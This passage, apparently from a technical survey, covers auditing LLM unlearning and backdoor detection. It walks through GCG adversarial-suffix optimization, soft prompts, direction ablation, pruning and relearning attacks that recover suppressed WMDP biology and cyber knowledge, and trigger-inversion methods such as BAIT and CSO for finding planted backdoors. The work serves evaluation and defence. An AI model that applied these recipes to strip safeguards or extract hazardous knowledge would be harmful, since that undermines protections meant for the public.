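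Suppose the model gives the unlearned answer with probability p each time a tester asks. It then gives some other answer with probability 1 − p. The tester starts afresh from the same prompt each time, so the attempts are independent, and the probability that none of k attempts produces the answer is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance of a leak on each attempt, is 1%, a single question will almost certainly show nothing. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The tester would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a leak.

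This formula applies to one question at a time and can mislead testers who apply it to an average leak rate. Suppose a model always leaks the answer to one of 100 questions about unlearned facts and never leaks the others. The average leak rate is 1%, but asking each question 100 times will still expose only that one answer. Testers should report how many questions leaked at least once, as well as the total number of leaks.

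*Leak@k* (2025) applies this idea to several unlearning methods. On a benchmark of news articles, every method leaked when the number of answers per question rose from 1 to 128 at a temperature of 0.8. On WMDP, a model unlearned with RMU leaked almost nothing when the randomness was low, but when it was high, leakage clearly rose with the number of answers.

The WMDP result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of choosing the correct one at least once in ten attempts. With low randomness, the same model would keep repeating one choice, so more attempts would not improve its score. A model that had lost the answers could therefore produce the pattern that *Leak@k* describes. Repeated sampling works better with open-ended questions whose answers are hard to guess, and a control model is needed to measure how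 often guessing succeeds.

A tester also has the advantage over most attackers of knowing the correct answer. If it appears once in 100 replies, the tester can recognize it, while someone trying to learn the fact would not know which of the 100 different replies to believe. A 1% leak shows that the fact is probably still in the model, but the leak may not be of much use to anyone. The risk is greater when the attacker can check answers independently, for example by trying a password or phone number.

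### Optimizing a prompt with gradients

With white-box access, a tester can have a program search for a prompt. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. It adds a string of tokens to the prompt and improves the string one token at a time.

1. **Choose a target and a loss.** The tester picks an output that the model should produce, often just the opening words of a cooperative answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this target, so a lower loss means that the target is more likely.
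2. **Compute a gradient for each position.** The string starts as filler. For every position in it, the program computes how the loss would change if the token there moved slightly toward each other token in the vocabulary. One backward pass through the model gives estimates for all positions and all tokens at once.
3. **List candidate swaps.** At each position, the program keeps the tokens with the most promising estimates, usually a few hundred.
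4. **Test some of the swaps.** The estimates are rough, because a real swap is a jump and not a slight movement. The program therefore picks several hundred swaps at random from the lists, each changing a single token, and runs the model to find the true loss for each one.
5. **Keep the best swap and repeat.** The program adopts the swap with the lowest loss and returns to the second step, typically for hundreds of rounds.

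The gradient makes the search practical. A string of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 640,000 single-token swaps, and testing them all in every round would take far too long.

Choosing a target for the prompt search is a problem when testing for unlearned facts, but not when testing refusals. If the tester uses the unlearned answer as the target, the search may find a string that spells out the answer or hints at it, so success would not show that the model still knows it. If the target is only a cooperative opening, the model may produce that opening and then continue with nonsense. For this reason, Chen and colleagues doubt that forcing the first few words would be enough to bring back a specific unlearned passage.

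### How Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack

Li and colleagues reported that GCG did not work against RMU, and a second group found the same. These early results suggested that unlearning could withstand GCG, but Łucki and colleagues suspected that the attack itself was flawed.

They compared three ways of protecting Zephyr-7B, the model that Li and colleagues had used. These were RMU, in the version its developers had released, NPO, which they trained themselves, and ordinary refusal training, for comparison. For the refusal training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case one of 80 stock refusals over the correct answer. They measured knowledge with the 1,273 WMDP questions on biology, taking as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. This can reveal knowledge even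 in a model that would refuse to answer in words.

They attribute the earlier failures to noise that persists through the rest of the text once RMU starts scrambling the activations. Standard GCG puts its string after the question, so the noise is already there by the time the model reaches the string. The noise also disrupts the signal that the search relies on.

Łucki and colleagues modified GCG in several ways and call the result enhanced GCG. They put the string before the question, so that it could prevent the model from recognizing the topic. They also changed the loss to favor activations close to those of the original model, in addition to a target output, and to give more weight to the earliest tokens, where the noise begins. Matching activations requires a copy of the original model or a good substitute, which a developer's own tester would have but an outsider might not.

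They optimized the string on only six questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had answered wrongly. They then put the string in front of every question in the test.

| Protection | Before the attack | With the optimized string | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% |

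The original model scored 64.4%. The six questions make up only 0.5% of the test, so they could account for at most half a percentage point of the gain. The string also raised the RMU model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 27.7% to 35.3%. The original model scored only 42.6% on these, so there was less to recover and the results are noisier.

NPO resisted the prompts better than refusal training did, and RMU resisted them less well. Łucki and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does. Their attacks on the activations and weights support this conclusion and recovered even more knowledge from RMU.

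### What the string may have added

Feng and colleagues object that such a string could itself encode the answers, and that the gain almost disappears when the model has to write its answers out (see the previous section). The second objection seems more serious because it suggests that the string restored the model's ability to pick the right multiple-choice letter but not to state the fact.

Łucki and colleagues also found that some of their strings made the RMU model discuss the questions fluently instead of producing gibberish, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The strings that gave the highest test scores did not always restore normal conversation. Picking the right letter on a multiple-choice test still requires some knowledge, so the scores are good evidence that the knowledge was not fully removed. They are weaker evidence that someone could get useful explanations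 from the model with a prompt.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state an "injection budget", meaning how much information an attack could have added, and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest using the adversarial compression ratio, which limits injection by design. It is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce that text exactly. If the shortest prompt that makes a model recite a 40-token passage about Mara Ellwood is eight tokens long, the ratio is 5. A prompt that short is unlikely to have contained the whole passage. The rest must have come from the model, either from memory or because the passage was easy to predict, and testers can use a control model to tell which.

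The ratio suits long passages better than short facts, since a one-word answer leaves nothing to compress. A high ratio strongly suggests that the model has kept the text, but a low one is inconclusive. Results also depend on the answer format. Feng and colleagues adapted the measure to 100 questions from each part of WMDP. When the model had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO reduced the success rate a little. When it had to write the answer, RMU still reduced the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

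### When an optimized attack finds nothing

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) shows that attacks requiring little computation can give very different results from those requiring more. One model it tests, a copy of Llama 3 8B unlearned with a method called OrthoGrad, scored 27.4% on biology questions. Enhanced GCG raised the score to 62.5%. The model scored only 24.7% under each of two black-box attacks, one of which leads up to the question over several turns of conversation, so a tester with only black-box access would have seen no sign of the knowledge.

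The identical black-box scores are suspicious, though, because two different attacks are unlikely to agree to two decimal places by chance. They would agree if both made the model answer every question with the same letter, in which case they disrupted the model and barely tested its knowledge. The same work also found that, in some cases, a black-box attack recovered more than the optimized prompts of enhanced GCG.

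Some unlearning methods seem to withstand the optimized attack too. In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for the layer where activations on the forget set and the retain set have the least in common, then retrain it so that its activations on forget-set text turn away from their original main directions. They applied this to Yi-6B-Chat, another small open model, and attacked the retrained model with enhanced GCG for up to 2,000 rounds.

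| Questions | Original | After FALCON | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 1,500 rounds | 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.4% | 27.7% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 42.6% | 25.3% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 25.8% | 24.7% |

The attack recovered almost nothing, and Hu and colleagues infer that FALCON fundamentally changes the model's internal representations. But the attack could also have failed because it did not suit FALCON. RMU had also looked resistant until someone redesigned the attack. Łucki and colleagues had designed their changes to the attack around RMU, including which layers' activations the search compares. Hu and colleagues gave the attack more rounds but describe no comparable adaptation to FALCON, and extra rounds help little if the search is optimizing for the wrong target.

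Hu and colleagues report enhanced GCG results only for the FALCON model, with no positive control. They could have used the copy of Yi-6B-Chat unlearned with RMU that they used as a comparison elsewhere. If enhanced GCG had recovered knowledge from that copy and not from the FALCON model, readers would at least know that the attack worked on this kind of model.

For the resistance tests, Hu and colleagues applied FALCON separately to each item in the forget set to make the unlearning more thorough. They do not mention doing this for the general knowledge tests, in which the model lost only 1.5 percentage points. The model that resisted the attack may therefore not be the one that kept its general abilities, so an auditor should ask for both results on the same set of weights.

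FALCON also changes only one layer, even fewer than RMU, so it too may only obscure knowledge, as RMU is suspected of doing. None of this shows that FALCON fails. In a fair test, the attacker would first study the method and then design a loss to attack it.

### Soft prompts

GCG is slow because it has to choose real tokens. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A tester with white-box access can skip the tokens and feed in embeddings directly, adjusting the numbers until the model produces the desired output. Researchers call the result a soft prompt, which need not correspond to any text a person could type.

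*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) used this method on the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of a set of questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. The best soft prompts raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. Combining them with repeated sampling raised it to 38.2%, but this score isn't fairly comparable with the original model's, because the original model had only one attempt at each question.

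Chen and colleagues suspected that soft prompts were too powerful to show whether a model retained a fact. For each TOFU question, they optimized a soft prompt to make the model give the correct answer, and counted how many soft tokens (embeddings that don't have to match real tokens) this took. If unlearning had worked, the unlearned models should have needed more soft tokens than the model trained on the biographies had needed before unlearning.

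| Version of Llama 2 7B | Average number of soft tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the biographies | 3.07 |
| Trained on the biographies | 2.95 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 3.34 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 3.11 |

The differences are well within the margin of error. The attack succeeded as easily on a model that had never seen the fictitious authors as on one trained on them, so its success is not evidence of what a model knows. Chen and colleagues then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have learned. A single soft token made the model produce 150 random characters, and ten soft tokens could produce more than 400.

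This is possible because a soft prompt can hold the entire answer. An embedding in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can store about 65,500 bits, compared with about 15 for an ordinary token. A string of 150 characters, each drawn at random from 94 possibilities, contains only about 980 bits. Optimizing the soft prompt amounts to a small amount of fine-tuning applied to the input.

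The danger is greatest when the tester optimizes a separate soft prompt for each question, with the correct answer as the target. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) avoids this by optimizing a soft prompt on half of the forget set and measuring accuracy on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger split the facts for fine-tuning. On most tasks and models, the soft prompts recovered little of the held-out half. Either those facts were gone, or a prompt that recovers some facts does not recover the others. To find out which, the tester has to look inside the model or change it.

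## Testing unlearned facts by changing the model's activations

If a search over prompts finds nothing, a tester with white-box access can keep the question the same and change the model's activations while it computes the answer. The main attack of this kind is direction ablation, which deletes the component of the activations along one direction. Because ablation only removes information, it is much less likely than an optimized prompt to supply the answer itself.

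### How direction ablation works

The method comes from research on refusals. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that chat models refuse harmful requests largely by means of a single direction in their activations. Łucki and colleagues suspected that unlearning works in a similar way. If it pushes the activations the same way on every question about the forbidden topic, a tester can measure the push and remove it:

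1. Run the original model and the unlearned model on the same prompts about the unlearned topic, and record their activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations of each model, and subtract the original model's average from the unlearned model's.
3. Divide the result by its own length. This gives a direction r of length 1.
4. While the unlearned model answers the test questions, replace each activation h at that layer with h − (h·r)r.

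The dot product h·r multiplies each number in h by the number in the same position in r and adds up the results. It measures how far h extends along r.

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. The original model's average is (1, 2, 2) and the unlearned model's is (4, 2, 6). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). On a new question, the unlearned model's activation is (5, 1, 5). Its dot product with r is 3 + 0 + 4 = 7. The tester subtracts 7r, which is (4.2, 0, 5.6), and the model continues with (0.8, 1, −0.6).

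If the original model's activation on this question was (2, 1, 1), then unlearning added (3, 0, 4). Ablation removed all of that addition, but also the small amount that the original activation had along r, so the result is close to the original but not identical. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so losing one direction usually does little harm, unless the model also uses that direction for something else.

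### What ablation recovered

Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers and ablated them all. They tested the same three models they had attacked with optimized prompts. Before any protection, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the biology questions and 58.1% on general knowledge.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology before ablation | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
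| Biology after ablation | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Recovered fraction | 101% | 45% | 62% |
| General knowledge before ablation | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| General knowledge after ablation | 57.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |

RMU had removed no knowledge that these questions could measure. The attack also shows that RMU blocks the knowledge in the layers it retrains. Ablating directions at only those layers (5, 6 and 7) was enough to recover everything, and ablating at layer 7 alone brought the score to 56.7%. Even a cruder version, which uses one direction for all layers, reached 54.2%.

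The direction at layer 7 can also be used to find which words in a question set off the block. When Łucki and colleagues added stray characters to those words, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Adding characters at regular intervals had made little difference. RMU's block therefore seems to depend on recognizing particular words.

Ablating a single layer raised NPO's score to 38% at most, so its block is probably spread over many layers. This difference from RMU fits how the two methods train a model. RMU pushes activations toward one fixed vector, which an average captures well. NPO acts only on the answers, so the model can change in different ways for different questions, and an average misses those differences. Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO.

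The scores for general knowledge weaken that conclusion. NPO had already lowered them by six points, and ablation lowered them by another six and a half. A damaged model answers fewer biology questions correctly, however much biology knowledge remains, so 45.1% is a lower limit on what NPO had left in place.

Ablating every layer of the NPO model reduced its general knowledge score to 25.6%, the level of guessing, so its 23.4% on the cybersecurity questions doesn't show whether the removed knowledge was still there. Ablating only layer 15 left general knowledge at 55.4% and raised the cybersecurity score slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%. Testers should always measure general ability during an attack, because a model damaged by the attack can score as low as one that has forgotten the facts.

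### Other ways to locate the block

A model turns the activations of its last layer into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the original Zephyr-7B, the right answers became readable at layer 19, and the best layer scored 66.2%. After refusal training, the best layer still scored 48.2%, compared with 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. The refusal-trained model apparently still forms the answer and overrides it in later layers. RMU scrambles the activations too early for an answer to form.

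*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that unlearning blocks the output while the model's internal activations keep the knowledge. The conjecture fits refusal training well. With RMU, however, the knowledge stays in the weights but hardly shows in the activations until someone removes the block, so a low logit lens score is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero. Łucki and colleagues scored weights by how much they mattered for forget-set text and for general knowledge, then pruned those that mattered only for forget-set text. In an unlearned model, the weights that matter most for this text include the ones that block the knowledge, so pruning them brings it back, whereas in an ordinary model pruning might destroy it. Removing 0.9% of the weights raised RMU to 54.0%, removing 2.0% raised NPO to 40.4%, and removing 2.4% raised refusal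 training to 50.4%. General knowledge fell by about two points for NPO and less than one for RMU, so small sets of weights account for much of the suppression.

Fine-tuning on other material can also undo unlearning. After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, the RMU model returned to 61.6%, the refusal-trained model to 57.0% and the NPO model to 52.7%, while general knowledge scores fell by less than two points. A thousand examples restored all three completely. Ten texts could hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. The NPO model also recovered more this way than under ablation, which supports the view that ablation had understated how much knowledge the model kept.

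Łucki and colleagues call these examples unrelated, but they came from general biology. For NPO and refusal training, they were also multiple-choice questions, like the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning on material without the forgotten facts can restore them. It studies small networks that learn logical formulas made of several clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning the networks on other clauses could bring it back. Erasure had often left the weights close to their old values, and fine-tuning consistently moved them back along the path they had taken during erasure, which random drift would not have done.

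Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations instead of deleting a direction. In the three-number example, subtracting 5r from (5, 1, 5) restores the original activation, (2, 1, 1). But the tester has to choose the right amount to subtract, and the same shift would distort the activations on a question where the block is inactive.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses steering vectors to recover information about forgotten authors from an unlearned model, without using those authors to compute the vectors. The researchers took the model from before unlearning and made a copy of it forget a different group of authors, drawn from the retain set. The difference in activations between the original model and this copy gave them a steering vector for each layer. Applying these vectors to the first unlearned model recovered forgotten information. Random vectors recovered much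 less, so the effect did not come from simply disturbing the model.

### Newer unlearning methods under the same attacks

NPO lost its apparent advantage when Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, ran a similar set of attacks on nine unlearned models. The original model scored 64.5% on the biology questions. The table gives results for five of the nine, including two versions of NPO that use different formulas to protect the retained knowledge.

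| Method | No attack | Logit lens | Ablation | Pruning | Enhanced GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 27.7% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 30.9% |
| NPO, first version | 28.8% | 27.7% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 32.2% |
| NPO, second version | 27.0% | 28.3% | 61.0% | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| SimNPO | 26.5% | 27.0% | 62.2% | 55.7% | 29.7% |
| Refusal training | 29.1% | 27.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% | 43.4% |

Ablation brought eight of the nine models to between 59.7% and 64.8%, and the ninth to 55.1%. The recovered fraction for the two NPO models was over 90%, about twice what Łucki and colleagues found.

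Two differences may explain this. The newer NPO models kept more of their general knowledge, scoring about 56% before the attack compared with 52.1% for the earlier model, so the earlier model's resistance may have come partly from damage. Dang, Hoang and colleagues also left out the first 40 tokens of each text when averaging activations, because the block may not yet be active there. They don't report general knowledge scores under attack, but a badly damaged model could not have scored above 60% in biology.

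The direction also worked across topics. The models had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity, and ablating a direction computed from cybersecurity prompts raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0% to 61.2%. The two NPO models' scores rose to 55.5% and 60.5%. A direction computed from cybersecurity prompts cannot contain the answers to biology questions, so this is strong evidence that ablation uncovers knowledge instead of adding it.

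Prompt attacks can miss knowledge that a model still has. In the last column of the table, enhanced GCG raised RMU's score only to 30.9%, although Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the same method. A tester who tried only this attack would have reported that the knowledge was gone, but ablation recovered almost all of it.

The same caution applies to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, which tested five methods with prompt attacks and found RMU by far the most robust on Llama 3 8B. No prompt attack raised the RMU model's biology score above 28.1%. But the model's score had also dropped from 100% to 26% on harmless questions about neighboring topics, and from 60.1% to 40.2% on general knowledge. Its resistance to prompts may largely reflect damage to the model, and is in any case weak evidence of how well RMU would resist ablation.

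Dang, Hoang and colleagues also add evidence that forget-set content acts like a backdoor trigger, an idea raised in a review by Ren and colleagues. One model unlearned with NPO scored 55.8% on general knowledge questions, but 25.2% when the questions contained a two-word phrase typical of the forget set.

### Methods that push toward a meaningful direction

RMU's random direction tends to make a model write gibberish. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) instead tried directions that represent a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. Its first method, representational addition, pushes forget-set activations along the chosen direction. The original model scored 63.9% on the biology questions.

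| Direction added | No attack | Logit lens | Ablation | Pruning | Enhanced GCG | Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 26.8% | 62.8% | 57.2% | 30.1% | 59.0% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 56.1% | 33.1% | 25.3% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 25.8% | 63.8% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 26.6% | 62.5% | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.8% |

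All four models withstood the logit lens, and most withstood enhanced GCG. Ablation succeeded against all four and also raised their general knowledge scores. The models that used truthfulness and sentiment seem to have resisted fine-tuning on five examples. However, that fine-tuning cut the truthfulness model's general knowledge score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so its low biology score may partly reflect damage. Fine-tuning on more examples, though still a small number, from the forget set or from related biology fully restored the forgotten knowledge.

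Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore it, and Dang, Hoang and colleagues also found that such articles made a weak attack. By contrast, the circuit-broken models of O'Brien and colleagues recovered quickly when fine-tuned on the same kind of text. One possible reason is that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues had drawn their retain set from the same collection of articles. Their models had already learned to treat such text as the original model did, so training on more of it would change the weights little. A tester who wants to use unrelated data should therefore choose data that the developer did not use for unlearning.

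Their second method, representational ablation, trains the model to remove a concept from its forget-set activations. Direction ablation was less effective here, raising the truthfulness version from 39.8% to 54.4% and the sentiment version from 38.8% to 50.7%. Presumably, deleting a direction works better when unlearning has added something than when it has removed something. The limited success of direction ablation is weak evidence of robustness, though, because both models had kept much of the knowledge before it was applied, and fine-tuning on five examples restored them to 63.8% and 58.1%.

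A different approach is to train the model until its activations no longer reveal what kind of text it is processing. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) did this for toxic language in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They trained a small classifier to predict from each token's activations whether the text is toxic, while training the language model to make the classifier fail. They report that the result withstands relearning and enhanced GCG where earlier methods fail. It is unclear whether the method would work for unlearned knowledge, because the models were small, with at most about two billion parameters, and avoiding toxic language is a different task from forgetting facts.

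### Detecting suppressed knowledge without an attack

*The Geometry of Ignorance*, also from November 2026, looks for suppressed knowledge in the pattern of activations, without trying to recover that knowledge or using the original model. The method runs each question through the model twice, once with the real name and once with the name disguised, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. This largely cancels the effect of the wording, leaving what the model associates with the name. The differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model contains knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

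To measure the scatter, the researchers divide the differences into ten groups, find the average direction of each group, and compute the average squared distance between those directions. The result is 0 if all ten directions are the same and 2 if they are at right angles. Across ten models, questions about TOFU's fictitious authors scored 1.2 higher on average than questions about Harry Potter, and the difference appeared in all ten. However, Harry Potter is a far more familiar name, so the measure may partly reflect whether the model recognizes the name.

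The results after unlearning are less clear. The researchers applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then compared the patterns with the success of four attacks. The strongest correlations over the whole set were about 0.5 in size, too weak to show that an individual model has lost the knowledge. More scatter correlated with less recovery from worked examples but, on a related measure, with more recovery from steering. Worked examples also recovered almost nothing from any of the models, so there was little recovery to predict.

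The results for gradient ascent are the hardest to reconcile. On Llama 3 8B, it reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but hardly changed the activation pattern, suggesting the knowledge was still there. Yet it was the only method against which steering consistently performed close to chance on all three models. Either steering missed the knowledge or the pattern reflects something other than recoverable facts. The first explanation seems more likely, since Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on other facts and recovered most of what gradient ascent had hidden. For now, the activation measure is best used to decide which models to attack first.

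### What ablation requires

Ablation works best when the tester has a copy of the model from before unlearning. A developer's own testers will usually have one, but an outside auditor may not. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes the same limit for a related attack on a toy network. That attack partly exposed a hidden feature by restoring one number saved from before the suppression, so it is impossible without an earlier copy.

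A tester who doesn't have the original model can still use direction ablation by running the unlearned model on prompts about the forbidden topic and on ordinary text, then taking the difference between the average activations. With this version, Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to between 52.5% and 54.6%, depending on the ordinary text, compared with about 65% when they used the original model. With the better of the two ordinary texts, this version matched the one that uses the original model for refusal training and did slightly better for NPO, reaching 49.4%.

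In both versions, the tester needs prompts that activate the block, because otherwise the averages contain no push to measure. For an unlearned fact, these prompts can come from the forget set, and prompts from another unlearned topic may be enough. For a backdoor, the prompts must contain the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

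## Searching for an unknown trigger by trigger inversion

A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can check a repair by measuring the attack success rate. More often, the tester knows only the behavior of concern, such as writing insecure code, and has to search for an input that causes it. Researchers call this trigger inversion because it works backward from the behavior to the trigger. In the hardest case, the tester knows neither the trigger nor the target behavior.

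In a 2026 post about their own searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that this last case is hopeless, which slightly overstates the difficulty. Their reason is that models have countless harmless habits that work like backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish. A tester who looked for any phrase that changes a model's behavior would get too many false alarms to find the real trigger. However, a tester can try every possible target when there are only a few, and one method can find an unknown target if it is a fixed sentence.

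### The inversion objective

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker might train one to label any picture as a cat if it has a small yellow square in the corner. In 2019, Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, which searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign pictures from all the other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the patch should resemble the trigger.

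Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, write out the same idea for language models. The tester collects ordinary prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, and looks for a string b that makes the target text a as likely as possible after all of them. The search minimizes

L(b) = − Σᵢ log p(a | xᵢ + b)

where xᵢ + b is a prompt with the candidate string added. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.9 after the first prompt, 0.8 after the second and 0.001 after the third. The three terms are then about 0.1, 0.2 and 6.9. The prompt on which the string fails dominates the sum, so the search favors strings that work on every prompt, as a trigger should.

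This objective is much harder to minimize for text than for images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. There are also far more targets to consider, since an image classifier may have only ten classes, while a language model can produce any sentence. Every token of the target also has to be correct, because one wrong word can change the rest of the reply.

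Because the target is unknown, Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four search methods, including GCG, for 1,000 rounds each. The loss fluctuated and ended at about 4.5 for all four, far above the 0.1 that the real trigger and target would have given.

### Finding the target first

BAIT avoids this problem by looking only for the target. Suppose an attacker trains a model to reply "The lighthouse sells blue bread" whenever the trigger is present. The model learns to produce this sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to follow "The lighthouse sells" with "blue bread", because it has hardly ever seen those words continue in another way. BAIT relies on this second association, which means the model tends to finish the sentence even without the trigger if a tester supplies the start.

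The search has five steps:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the model's vocabulary. Make that token the first word of the reply to every prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the token with the highest average to all the replies.
3. Repeat until the reply ends or reaches a maximum length.
4. Score the resulting sentence by the average probability of the tokens chosen.
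5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary and keep the sentence with the highest score.

The averages stay low for an ordinary first token because it leads to different replies to different prompts, while the first token of a planted target leads to the same sentence every time. The tests in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) count a model as backdoored if its best score is above 0.9.

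Shen and colleagues also derive an approximate lower limit for these probabilities, assuming that the target text appears only in the poisoned examples. For example, if 1% of the training data is poisoned and the model gives a ten-token target with 80% probability when the trigger is present, each further token of the target should have a probability of at least 0.78 without the trigger.

With only 20 prompts, the averages can be misleading. One planted target began with "We have", but after "We" the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. The simple search chose "are" and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT handles misleading averages by looking one step ahead when several tokens have similar probabilities, and choosing the one after which the next token has the highest probability. If the probabilities are spread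 very widely, it stops searching from that first token to save time.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models and measured how well its scores separated backdoored models from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger.

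However, BAIT works only if the target is a roughly fixed text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoor in Llama 2 7B that makes the model comply with harmful requests, so its replies differ from request to request. BAIT classified this model as clean. BAIT would probably also miss the backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, since there is no single program for it to find.

BAIT does not return the trigger either. If BAIT still finds the target sentence in a model that a developer claims to have repaired, some trace of the backdoor must remain in the weights. But this does not show that a user could still type an input that makes the model produce the sentence.

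### Growing a trigger one token at a time

Searching for the trigger itself is more practical when the model works as a classifier with one-word answers, such as "positive" and "negative", because the tester can try each answer as the target. But many words complicate the search by pushing the model toward an answer simply through their meaning. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review may make the model call it positive, even without a backdoor.

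Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tackle this with a penalty on such words. They score each candidate trigger z by adding two quantities, and lower scores are better:

score(z) = M(z) + λ · K(z)

M(z) measures how well the candidate works, as the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the target answer, averaged over reviews that should not get the target answer. It runs from 1, when the candidate has no effect on a confident model, to −1, when the model is certain of the target answer. K(z) measures how similar the model's activations are for the candidate and for genuine positive reviews, and λ sets how much this similarity counts against the candidate.

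The search first discards words that the model already rated as strongly positive or negative before fine-tuning. It scores every remaining token and keeps the best 20. It then adds each possible token to each of those 20, in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and does the same for three tokens.

The researchers tried this on ten copies of FLAN-T5 small, five of which had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously". The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models. They show the three-token results for two of the models, where the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. This was a small test of a small model, but earlier papers on trigger inversion for language models had not shown that their methods could recover the planted phrase at all.

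### The subspace method

The same group improved the penalty in June 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, call the method class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO. Instead of comparing the candidate itself with positive reviews, it looks at what the candidate does to a negative one. The penalty compares two changes in the model's activations:

- the change when the tester adds the candidate to a negative review
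- the difference between that negative review and a genuinely positive one

The penalty is the average cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A word like "magnificent" has a high penalty because it makes the model represent a negative review more like a positive one, while a planted trigger has a low penalty because it changes the answer without doing this. The table shows the effect on a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

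| Token | Rank by effect alone | Rank with the CSO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 830 | 2 |

Without the penalty, a search that keeps only the 20 best tokens would have dropped "seriously" in the first round.

The larger tests used Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. With a three-token trigger, the ten backdoored models had 30 trigger tokens to recover in total. CSO recovered 25 or all 30, depending on how the researchers had poisoned the data, and the other methods recovered between 0 and 12. When the trigger was a single token, CSO found it in all ten models, but so did the same search without the penalty.

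CSO also wrongly flagged only one of ten clean models as backdoored. Without the penalty, it flagged all ten and never identified the right target in the backdoored models.

The method needs two settings, the layer to measure and the weight of the penalty. To choose them, the tester makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and picks the settings that work best for finding it. This could also serve as a positive control. If the search can't find a backdoor that the tester has just planted, its failure to find another one is weak evidence that none exists.

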